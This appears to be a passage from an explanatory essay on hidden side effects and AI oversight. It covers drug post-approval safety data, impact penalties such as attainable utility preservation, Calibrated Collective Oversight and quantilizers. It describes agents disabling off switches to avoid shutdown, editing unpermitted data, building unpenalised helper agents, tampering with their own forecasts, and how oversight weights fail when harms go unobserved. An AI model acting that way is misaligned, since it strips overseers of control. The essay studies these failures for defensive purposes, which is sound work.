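*Post-approval safety issues with innovative drugs* (Mol, Arnardottir and colleagues, 2013) makes the comparison that Downing and colleagues did not. It grades 279 drugs approved in Europe between 1999 and 2011 by how innovative they were and counts those that had a serious safety issue after approval, meaning a safety-related withdrawal or an official letter warning doctors of a new serious risk.

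| Level of innovation | Drugs | Drugs with a serious safety issue | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 59 | 15 (25%) | 1.76 (0.82–3.77) |
| Moderate | 63 | 13 (21%) | 1.61 (0.76–3.41) |
| Modest | 34 | 8 (24%) | 1.25 (0.51–3.06) |
| Not innovative | 123 | 17 (14%) | 1 (comparison group) |

The hazard ratio of 1.76 means that first safety issues appeared at a rate 76% higher among innovative drugs than among drugs that were not innovative. The difference was statistically significant before adjustment ($p = 0.036$) but not after, and Mol and colleagues conclude that more innovation was "not clearly related" to more risk.

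That description of the result is fair, but the result is not evidence of no difference, because only 53 of the drugs had a safety issue, too few for a precise estimate. The interval for important innovations runs from a rate 18% lower than the comparison group's to nearly four times as high. All three estimated rates are higher than the comparison group's, and they rise with the level of innovation, as one would expect if innovation brought more unnoticed risk.

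*How Safe and Innovative Are First-in-Class Drugs Approved by Health Canada* covers 292 drugs approved between 1997 and 2012. Of the 98 first-in-class drugs, 33 (34%) later had a serious safety warning or were withdrawn, compared with 49 of the other 194 (25%). The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$), and the study concludes that the two groups were equally safe. That conclusion is too strong, because the odds ratio is about 1.5, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.9 to 2.6.

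The diseases the drugs treated probably explain some of the difference, and may explain much of it. Drugs for cancer and the immune system had more warnings than most, and they made up 36% of the first-in-class drugs but 18% of the others. Among the remaining drugs, 27% of the first-in-class ones had a warning or withdrawal, compared with 24% of the rest.

Eleven of the Canadian drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons. Six of these, including the painkiller rofecoxib and the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, were not first in class. The withdrawal rate was slightly higher for first-in-class drugs (5% against 3%), but there were too few withdrawals for the difference to mean much.

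In the Canadian study, independent assessors judged 16 of the 98 first-in-class drugs to be real therapeutic advances, compared with 9 of the other 194. A regulator who had refused every first-in-class drug would have avoided 33 drugs that later had safety problems, but would also have rejected nearly two-thirds of the advances.

### Warnings that cover a whole class

In *Post-marketing safety-related regulatory actions on first-in-class drugs*, Ikeda, Kaneko and Narukawa (2020) found that whether first-in-class drugs did worse than other new drugs depended on which safety actions they counted. They looked for later withdrawals and boxed warnings due to adverse reactions among drugs approved in the United States from 2003 to 2013. When they counted all of these, first-in-class drugs did no worse, with an odds ratio of 0.96 (95% interval 0.57 to 1.61). When they excluded allergic reactions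 and warnings that applied to a whole class of drugs, first-in-class drugs had about twice the odds of a withdrawal or boxed warning, with an odds ratio of 2.06 (1.20 to 3.55).

Class-wide warnings can hide a difference between first-in-class drugs and drugs from established classes. Suppose a study covers 100 of each. Regulators find a serious risk specific to the individual drug in 20 of the first group and 10 of the second, and they add warnings to those drugs. They then discover that one established class damages the liver and add a warning to all 10 of its members in the study. Both groups now have 20 drugs with warnings.

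Whether to count those 10 warnings depends on the question. To learn whether a new mechanism brings surprises of its own, one should leave them out, as Ikeda and colleagues did. But those 10 drugs exposed patients to risks that nobody had noticed at approval, even though they worked in a familiar way. The 0.96 is arguably the better figure for an overseer who wants to know how much unnoticed harm she will let through.

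The class-wide warnings also show that an option isn't necessarily safe because it resembles familiar ones. Ten similar options may share an unnoticed flaw, so a lack of complaints about nine of them is weak evidence that the tenth is safe, unless someone has looked for the flaw. Once someone finds it in one option, however, they know to check the others for it.

### How scrutiny affects the count

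These studies count risks that people discovered, and people discover more where they look harder. Suppose 30% of first-in-class drugs and 30% of other drugs have a serious risk that the trials missed. If regulators and doctors eventually uncover 80% of these risks in first-in-class drugs but only 60% in the others, the warning rates will be 24% and 18%. That is the same ratio as in the Canadian study, but here it arises only because people scrutinized the novel drugs more closely.

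Some evidence suggests that harm is found more often when people look for it. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs. The FDA had required further studies of each drug's benefit, and for 13 of the drugs those studies also had to examine safety. Safety actions followed for 12 of the 13 (92%), compared with 24 of the other 39 (62%). They suggest that active monitoring helps to find harm. But the FDA may have asked for safety analyses where it already suspected a problem, which would produce the same pattern.

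Wider use can have a similar effect. Manfouo and Seifert (2025), in *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval*, looked at 190 drugs that entered the German market between 2004 and 2011. Of those that became widely prescribed, 33% had a safety letter that might affect prescribing, compared with 17% of those that did not. Their explanation is that a rare reaction is more likely to be noticed when more patients take the drug. This could make novel drugs look worse or better, depending on how many patients take them. A first-in-class drug for a rare disease might have few warnings only because few people have taken it.

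The drug studies also cannot separate the three claims about novelty. A drug enters the count if it has a serious risk that the trials miss and somebody later finds. A higher count could therefore mean that harm was more common or that the trials caught less of it. To tell which, researchers would also need to know how many drugs of each kind failed in trials because of side effects. The number of warnings is poor evidence about the spread of harm, because it gives little information about how many patients each risk harmed.

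Together, the results are compatible with anything from no difference to about a doubling of unnoticed risk, and a modest increase looks most likely. They are not fully independent, because the European, American and Canadian studies cover overlapping periods and probably many of the same drugs. None of the intervals reaches 4, so a sixfold difference, as in the invented example, looks unlikely for medicines.

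An overseer of AI may not be able to count on the difference being this small. Drug trials record whatever goes wrong with patients, including problems nobody predicted, so they should catch unfamiliar harms better than software tests do. The comparison drugs were also new molecules, so these studies compare more novel options with less novel ones and include no group of drugs as familiar as aspirin.

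### AI research ideas before and after people try them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the closest experiment with AI proposals. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated research ideas from an AI as more novel than ideas from human researchers, without knowing which were which. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of these ideas, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher received one idea at random within topics they had chosen and spent about 100 hours on it. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

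| Average rating from 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones on every measure. The AI's ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall, because reviewers gave both groups similar scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The optimizer's curse doesn't easily explain it either, because the researchers did not pick the highest-rated ideas.

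The experiment mostly measured how far the AI's methods fell short of reviewers' expectations, which is a different problem from a method that works but has harmful side effects. A few of the weaknesses do count as hidden side effects. For example, reviewers of the written ideas almost entirely overlooked heavy resource requirements, and after one AI idea was carried out, a reviewer complained that it needed a great deal of computing power.

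The experiment also compared AI ideas with human ones, not novel ideas with familiar ones. The AI's ideas had looked more novel beforehand, but writing style alone might make an idea look novel, and the difference vanished once reviewers saw the finished work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, give another reason not to equate AI ideas with novel ones. They asked nine language models for ideas based on the same earlier papers that had preceded real research projects. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ones. An AI that keeps using the same approach may produce ideas that differ in their details but follow a familiar pattern.

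The AI in the experiment was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and current models may well do better. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to the question, but none repeats the before-and-after comparison. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that economics papers written by AI were worse than papers written by people, by 2.23 standard deviations in the quality of their ideas and 0.90 in the quality of their execution. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested how well a judge could assess ideas from text alone. In 10 of 26 pairs, the judge preferred an untested rewrite of an idea to the version that the researchers had carried out. The rewrites may have been good ideas, but the judge could not see what the researchers had learned by testing theirs.

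In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating novelty from AI origin. They gave six language models the research literature up to the end of 2025, asked them for proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. Eleven reviewers scored 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which was which. Half of the proposals shared an idea with one of the 2026 papers, and the other half had no human counterpart.

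All the proposals came from AI, so authorship doesn't explain the difference between the half that had human counterparts and the half that didn't. On a scale from 0 to 100, reviewers rated expected success at an average of 54 for proposals with a counterpart and 47 for those without. For feasibility, the averages were 66 and 61. Overall ratings barely differed (39 and 38), so the proposals without a counterpart were weaker mainly in whether they would work.

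This only loosely fits the claim that unfamiliar ideas do worse on average. With 48 proposals in each half, the differences could be partly due to chance. A proposal might also lack a counterpart because researchers had considered the idea and found it unpromising, which would make it unpopular but not novel. And the reviewers judged expected success from text, as the first reviewers in the experiment by Si and colleagues did when they overrated the AI's ideas.

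## Penalising side effects with impact measures

Novel options may carry somewhat more hidden harm than familiar ones, but an overseer still can't tell which of them do. Impact measures give her a reason to mark some options down more than others. An impact measure is a number for how much an action changes the world, and the AI subtracts it from the action's benefit when it ranks its options. A harmful change can then lower an option's rank even if nobody thought to put that harm on a list. (A large change need not be an unfamiliar one: draining a lake changes a great deal, though people have drained many lakes.)

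Today's AI agents sometimes make changes nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also changed something it had no permission to change.

Most impact penalties lead the AI to maximise something of the form

$$U(a) - \lambda\, d(a, a_0),$$

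where $U(a)$ is the benefit of action $a$, $a_0$ is the baseline action (such as doing nothing), $d$ is a measure of how far the results of the two actions differ, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the price of change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, justify the penalty by Shah and colleagues' point that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. Whoever computes $d$ also needs a model that predicts what each action will do, as Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out.

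### Forecasts with and without the AI

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give the AI the objective $u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the value of its task, such as filtering spam, $R$ is the penalty and $\mu$ is the penalty's weight. They cap $u$ so that the AI can't offset the penalty for an enormous change with an enormous gain in $u$.

Their baseline is a world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world some probability, they imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI forecasts the future twice, first supposing that the signal arrived ($X$) and then that it did not ($\neg X$). The penalty measures how much the two forecasts differ.

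Comparing every detail would be useless, because any action rearranges atoms and the differences spread. So Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V$ is a combination of values for all of them, the penalty is

$$R = \max_V \left| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

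The variables don't have to be connected to any particular harm, since there are so many that an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself.

Comparing forecasts also misses effects that the AI could not have predicted. Suppose the AI serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this changes his vote, which decides a close election. The effect is large, but the AI's forecasts with and without the breakfast are almost the same, so the penalty is small.

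### Counting what the agent can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure change by what the agent can no longer bring about. They write $R(x; y)$ for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In between, it can shrink as the number of steps grows. If $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the baseline state, their penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $y$ in the set $S$:

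$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big).$$

Some earlier methods considered only whether the agent could get back to one particular state. Under such a penalty, breaking one vase already incurs the maximum, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. Averaging over all possible states makes the penalty grow with each vase broken. For example, a room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has eight possible states. If we ignore the number of steps needed to reach a state, breaking one vase puts four of the eight out of reach and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875.

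The penalty must still let the agent break things when its task requires it, such as eggs for an omelette, but deter it from breaking a vase it could walk around. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the penalty's weight to separate these cases. The reward for making the omelette should exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase should not exceed the penalty for breaking it.

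### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most value the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best on that goal. Let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing and $R(s,a)$ for the reward on the agent's actual task. The agent then maximises

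$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units in which anyone measures the auxiliary goals.

Alice sends the robot to the purple door, and the vase is in its way. In this invented calculation, the robot has three auxiliary goals and $\lambda$ is 0.5. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action.

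| | Do nothing | Short route, through the vase | Long route, around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value attainable from displaying the vase | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Value attainable from keeping the floor clean | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Value attainable from stacking boxes | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Change divided by 20 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reward minus penalty | 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

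The robot goes around the vase, and would do so at any penalty weight from just above 0.2 up to 9. Unlike Shah and colleagues' robot, it doesn't need evidence that Alice cares about vases, as long as one of its auxiliary goals depends on the vase.

The long route also incurs a small penalty for making the boxes easier to stack. Turner and colleagues penalise increases in a robot's ability to achieve goals, as well as decreases, to discourage it from preventing its own shutdown. A robot that expects someone to switch it off can achieve more on nearly every goal by disabling its off switch. If only decreases counted, it could do so without penalty.

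The method was tested in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, with auxiliary goals drawn at random. Five such goals were enough to prevent side effects.

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
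| Disabling its off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues attribute the two failures of relative reachability to its baseline and to its ignoring increases in reachability. They expected it to pass every test if both were changed. The planning agents in these tests had a perfect model of their world, and a version of AUP that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test.

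### What counts as doing nothing

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent penalised for changes from this baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because otherwise the customer would eat it, which would count as a change.

If the baseline is instead how the world would be if the agent had never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has saved the vase, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent leaves it alone.

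This step-by-step baseline can miss delayed damage. An agent that puts a vase on the belt changes little at that moment, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To count the damage, the agent has to compare projections of what will happen if it acts and if it does nothing. The baseline also gives the agent no reason to undo its own effects, even when it should. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which a robot opens the front door to go shopping and the wind may then knock over a vase. The robot should close the door behind it, but it incurs the whole penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it.

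Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an AI is driving along a winding road, the car crashes whenever the AI stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an impact measure comparing the AI's actions with doing nothing would not penalise it for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

When people decide whether to approve an option, the natural baseline is to reject it and keep whatever is in use. The penalty then discourages changes to the current arrangement, including changes that fix its faults. If the company's old importer has the two-dot flaw, a new importer without the flaw incurs a penalty for being different.

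### Calibrated Collective Oversight

AUP needs the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, which is hard to compute outside a gridworld, and somebody has to guess the weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid both problems with a method they call Calibrated Collective Oversight. Several overseers, who may be weaker than the AI they supervise, each give every option a score. If overseer $i$ gives option $a$ the score $q_i(a)$, the penalty is

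$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|,$$

and the AI picks the option with the highest $U(a) - \lambda\Delta(a)$. The overseers needn't agree about what is good. It is enough that their scores for a harmful option differ from their scores for the baseline.

The weight changes with experience. After each decision, the system records a loss $\ell$, which in the simplest case is 1 if the chosen option did harm and 0 if it did not. It then updates the weight to

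$$\lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.3, a harmful choice raises the weight by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03, so nine harmless choices cancel one harmful one.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first $n$ decisions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

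where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the AI always choose the baseline. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and the weight starts at zero, the limit after 300 decisions is about 13.7% for a target of 10%. The proof holds even if an opponent chooses the situations, but it assumes that the baseline is harmless and that the system observes every loss.

A test of the method used 300 real software issues. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In roughly half of the tasks, the most thorough patch contained a deliberate security flaw. The quickest patch, which never contained one, served as the baseline. The scores came from ten reviews by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each covering the issue, the patch and four randomly chosen files from the project.

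For comparison, the last column below gives the share of tasks one would expect to solve by ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the most thorough patch and the quickest, with the odds set to give the same rate of flaws.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches chosen | Tasks solved | Tasks solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
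| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

With a 10% target, the share of flawed patches fell from 55.0% to 9.7%, while the share of solved tasks fell from 29.0% to 15.3%. The random mix would also meet the target and would solve only about one task fewer out of 300, so the result provides little evidence about whether the overseers could recognise a flawed patch. The weight can settle at the right level even with poor scores, because the system gets feedback after every task on whether the patch it chose was flawed.

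The scores seem to have helped more in text-based games with ethical choices. In one game, with a 10% target, the violation rate fell from 30.0% to 8.2% and the AI kept 76% of its unconstrained reward. A random mix would have kept roughly 69%, though rewards varied a lot between runs.

The method also adapts quickly. When Overman and Bayati raised the share of tasks with a flawed patch from 20% to 80% partway through a sequence, the method's rate of flawed choices in that stretch was 6.1%, against a target of 5%. With an adjustable majority vote among the overseers, the rate was 18.2%.

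### When overseers see no difference

A harmful option stops beating the baseline once its penalty is as large as its advantage in utility. Let $B$ be the largest advantage that any option has over the baseline, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest penalty $\Delta$ that any harmful option incurs. Overman and Bayati show that no harmful option can win if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{B}{\kappa}.$$

If $B$ is 0.8 and every harmful option changes the overseers' scores by at least 0.5 in total, a weight of 1.6 is enough to guarantee safety. If the smallest change is 0.01, the weight has to be 80. If it is zero, no weight is enough, because the penalty is zero whatever the weight. Hidden side effects tend to produce this last case, since overseers who run the same checks will give a flawed importer and a sound one the same scores.

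Unreliable scores can raise the necessary weight further. If the overseers' errors add up to at most $\sigma$ for any one option, they can reduce the difference between two options by as much as $2\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.04$, a difference of 0.10 could shrink to 0.02, and the necessary weight would then be five times as high.

Raising the weight can even lead the AI to choose a harmful option over a good one. Suppose the company's old importer is the baseline and the AI has two replacements:

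- A sound importer with an unusual design has a utility advantage of 0.8, and its scores differ from the old importer's by 0.5.
- An importer with the two-dot flaw has an advantage of 0.6, and its scores differ by only 0.01.

With no penalty, the AI picks the sound option. At any weight between about 0.41 and 60, it picks the flawed one. It goes back to the old importer only at weights of 60 or more. With the step size above, raising the weight from 0.41 to 60 would take about 220 harmful choices in a row, all of them noticed.

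The sound importer's scores might even differ from the baseline's because the overseers like it better. The penalty counts differences in both directions, so an option that every overseer rates two points above the baseline gets the same penalty as one they all rate two points below it.

### When nobody observes the harm

A harm that nobody observes enters the update as a loss of zero. With a step of 0.3 and a target of 0.1, the weight then changes by

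$$0.3 \times (0 - 0.1) = -0.03$$

when it should change by

$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.1) = +0.27.$$

So the system becomes slightly more permissive after a harm that should have made it much more cautious.

Over many decisions, the method holds the rate of observed harm near the target. If people observe only a quarter of the harms, a 10% target allows a true harm rate of about 40%. In the coding experiment, 55% of the most thorough patches were flawed. If people had noticed fewer than about 18% of those flaws, the observed rate would have stayed below 10% without any penalty. The penalty's weight would have dropped to zero, and the AI would have had its first choice every time.

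Overman and Bayati extend their guarantee to imperfect feedback. Random errors that average out have little effect on it in the long run. If errors don't average out, the limit on the loss rate rises by the size of the largest possible error. A completely missed harm is an error of 1, which raises the limit above 100%, so the guarantee no longer holds any information about the loss rate.

Late feedback is less serious than feedback that never arrives. A delay of up to $D$ decisions adds $D/n$ to the limit after $n$ decisions. But a company that approves ten options a week and learns of harms up to four years later has a delay of about 2,000 decisions, and the guarantee limits nothing for at least that long. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that feedback is often sparse in practice, and that a method for controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

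### Effects that the AI can predict

In the older proposals, the AI computes the penalty from its own predictions, so the penalty can cover effects that the overseer cannot check. Suppose the AI's model of the world includes what a maliciously crafted archive would do to the importer, but nobody has asked about attackers. If one of the coarse variables is the number of files changed outside the destination folder, the AI will predict a change in that variable and penalise the importer before the overseer sees it. Christiano's rating with hindsight would draw on the same knowledge, but it would also require the AI to predict what a person would think of the flaw.

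Calibrated Collective Oversight loses most of this advantage because the scores come from the overseers. But it allows any scoring rule, so designers could include scores based on the AI's own forecasts.

An impact measure does not penalise effects that are missing from the AI's model. If the AI does not foresee that its reconstructing importer will occasionally alter a figure in a contract, its forecasts for contracts are the same with and without the importer. This limit is hard to remove, because a measure that also penalised unpredictable effects would forbid everything. Naiff and Goel note that even lifting a finger can alter the weather and, through it, who is born.

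The early gridworld tests could not reveal this weakness in agents that had perfect models. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that existing impact measures suit only fairly simple environments because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent expects to be able to achieve each auxiliary goal, given its beliefs before and after the action. Avoiding this penalty takes priority over the task. The agent no longer needs to observe everything, but an effect to which it assigns zero probability still does not add to the penalty.

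The AI must also forecast honestly. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI able to modify itself could alter the part that estimates the probabilities, and so change the penalty.

### Serious harm with a small footprint

Even when the AI foresees a harm, the harm may be small by the chosen measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reaction releases 50 tonnes of oxygen a day and another releases 2 tonnes of poison, with equal production. The AI chooses the reaction that releases poison. Giving the penalty a lower weight doesn't change that choice, and a high enough weight only makes the AI shut the plant down.

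Naiff and Goel discuss a more extreme case, in which an AI calculates that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth's motion and shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. A wrong digit in a contract could ruin a company, but its measured impact would be even smaller.

A measure based on attainable goals works better if one of the goals depends on the thing at risk. In the chemical plant, "keep the river fit to drink from" would work. But somebody has to think of that goal or happen to draw it at random, and impact measures were originally attractive because nobody would have to list what matters. Lindner and colleagues regard the choice of these values as an open problem.

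Searching through many options adds to the difficulty. Once the penalty is part of the score, the AI looks for options with high visible benefits and low measured impact. The overseer can then worry less about the harms that the measure detects, but the option that scores highest among a million candidates may do so because of a harm that the measure barely detects.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that several AIs might each have a low impact but a large combined impact. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent penalised for increasing its own power can get around the penalty by building a second agent that isn't subject to it and having that agent do the work.

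### The price of wanted changes

People often use AI because they want something to change, and a penalty on change doesn't distinguish a cure for cancer from a disaster of the same size. It also discourages good side effects. If the AI at the chemical plant found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, it would be penalised for using it.

A natural way to choose the weight is to start so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe, because the range of weights at which the AI acts safely may be very narrow or may not exist. Suppose a good option has a benefit of 10 and an impact of 100, while a harmful one has a visible benefit of 15 and an impact of 120. The AI does nothing until the weight drops below 0.125, and at every weight below that it prefers the harmful option, so it never chooses the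 good one.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty. If the AI's job is to send a message, designers can compare only worlds in which the same message goes out. The penalty then limits all of the AI's effects except those that come through the message, and the message itself may be dangerous.

They also describe a way to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each acts as though the other had never been switched on. On that assumption the laser will miss, so supplying a coordinate has little impact. In fact both coordinates are supplied, and the laser hits the asteroid. But the scheme depends on neither AI noticing that the other is running, and somebody has to design a separate scheme for each wanted effect.

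A penalty on one known kind of harm can block fewer useful actions than a broader penalty. In an experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could grant one another favours, some of which would harm an absent team. A penalty on harming that team reduced the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours that agents granted fell only from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experimenters could target the penalty this narrowly because they already knew which harm to look for.

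Software agents can also limit side effects without an impact penalty. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a test environment that labels each tool by whether it only reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible such as sending an email. The agent must ask the user before doing anything irreversible, so it can still make large changes that the user wants. The labels cover only effects that someone has declared, and the caution that small models learned in this environment transferred only partly to tools they had not seen before.

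## Restricting the choice to familiar options

An overseer can also restrict an AI to options that resemble ones people have already tried. This rule, called conservatism, avoids unfamiliar options even when no one has found a particular harm in them. An option's familiarity is separate from its impact, so conservatism can miss options that an impact penalty catches, and vice versa.

| | Low measured impact | High measured impact |
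|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An importer that unpacks archives in the usual way | Draining a lake to build houses |
| Novel | An importer that reconstructs documents with a statistical model | Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth |

An impact penalty does little to discourage the reconstructing importer, because its occasional wrong figures count as almost no change. A preference for familiar options rules out that importer but lets the AI drain the lake, which an impact penalty would discourage. Both rules discourage the spraying.

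Neither rule reliably stops the ordinary importer, even if it has the two-dot flaw. Most of the hidden side effects that researchers have measured in AI-written code are of this kind, so conservatism can't replace security tests.

### Choosing at random from the top of a trusted distribution

The best-known conservative rule with a mathematical guarantee is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, which might weight each by how likely a person is to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

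Let $D$ be the trusted distribution and $q$ the top fraction. For the importer, $D$ could be the programs the company's own programmers would write, ranked by the overseer's predicted rating. If $q$ is 1, the AI imitates the programmers. As $q$ approaches zero, the AI gets closer to always choosing the best-rated program they might write.

Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each option there by at most $1/q$ and rules out the rest. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer picks option $a$, then

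$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Suppose option $a$ has a hidden cost $C(a)$ that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,C(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[C].$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected cost is therefore at most 100 times that of an option drawn from the trusted distribution. The derivation assumes only that $C$ is never negative. Because the method limits the probability of every option, the bound holds whichever options turn out to be costly, even if nobody could have recognised the cost.

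Suppose one in 10,000 of the programmers' importers has a flaw that will cost the company $1 million, an average cost of $100 per importer. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks a flawed importer at most 1% of the time, for an expected cost of at most $10,000. If the AI instead draws a million importers from the same distribution and proposes the best-rated one, about 100 of them will have the flaw. If the flaw also raises the rating, the AI will almost certainly propose a flawed one.

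The overseer gives up some visible merit for this protection. In the normal model behind the selection formula, the top 1% of candidates ($q = 0.01$) have an average merit of 2.67, compared with 4.86 for the best of a million. Reducing $q$ to 0.0001 raises the average merit to 3.96, but it also raises the limit on expected harm 100-fold.

### When the limit stops being useful

If one in 50 of the programmers' importers has the two-dot flaw, the limit on the quantilizer's probability of choosing a flawed one is $0.02/0.01$, or 200%, which is no limit. The overseer needs good reason to think that flaws are rare, though she doesn't need to know which importers are flawed.

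Rare disasters make that hard to establish. An accident that happens once in 10 million uses and costs $10 billion adds $1,000 to the average cost per use, but people could use such options for decades without seeing one. At $q = 0.01$, that $1,000 raises the limit by $100,000.

Unnoticed benefits can also mislead her. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out the guarantee when the unseen part of an option's value may be positive. Suppose half of the trusted options have an unseen benefit of 10 and the other half an unseen harm of 10. These effects average to zero, so the distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful half also has the higher ratings, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ picks only from that half and does 10 units of harm. To use the simple bound, the overseer has to count harms without subtracting benefits.

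MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an AI makes three choices in a row with $q = 0.01$, a particular combination of choices can be $100^3$, or a million, times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. This matters when each step is harmless alone but the combination is harmful. If the AI quantilizes over whole plans instead, the factor stays at 100, but this requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

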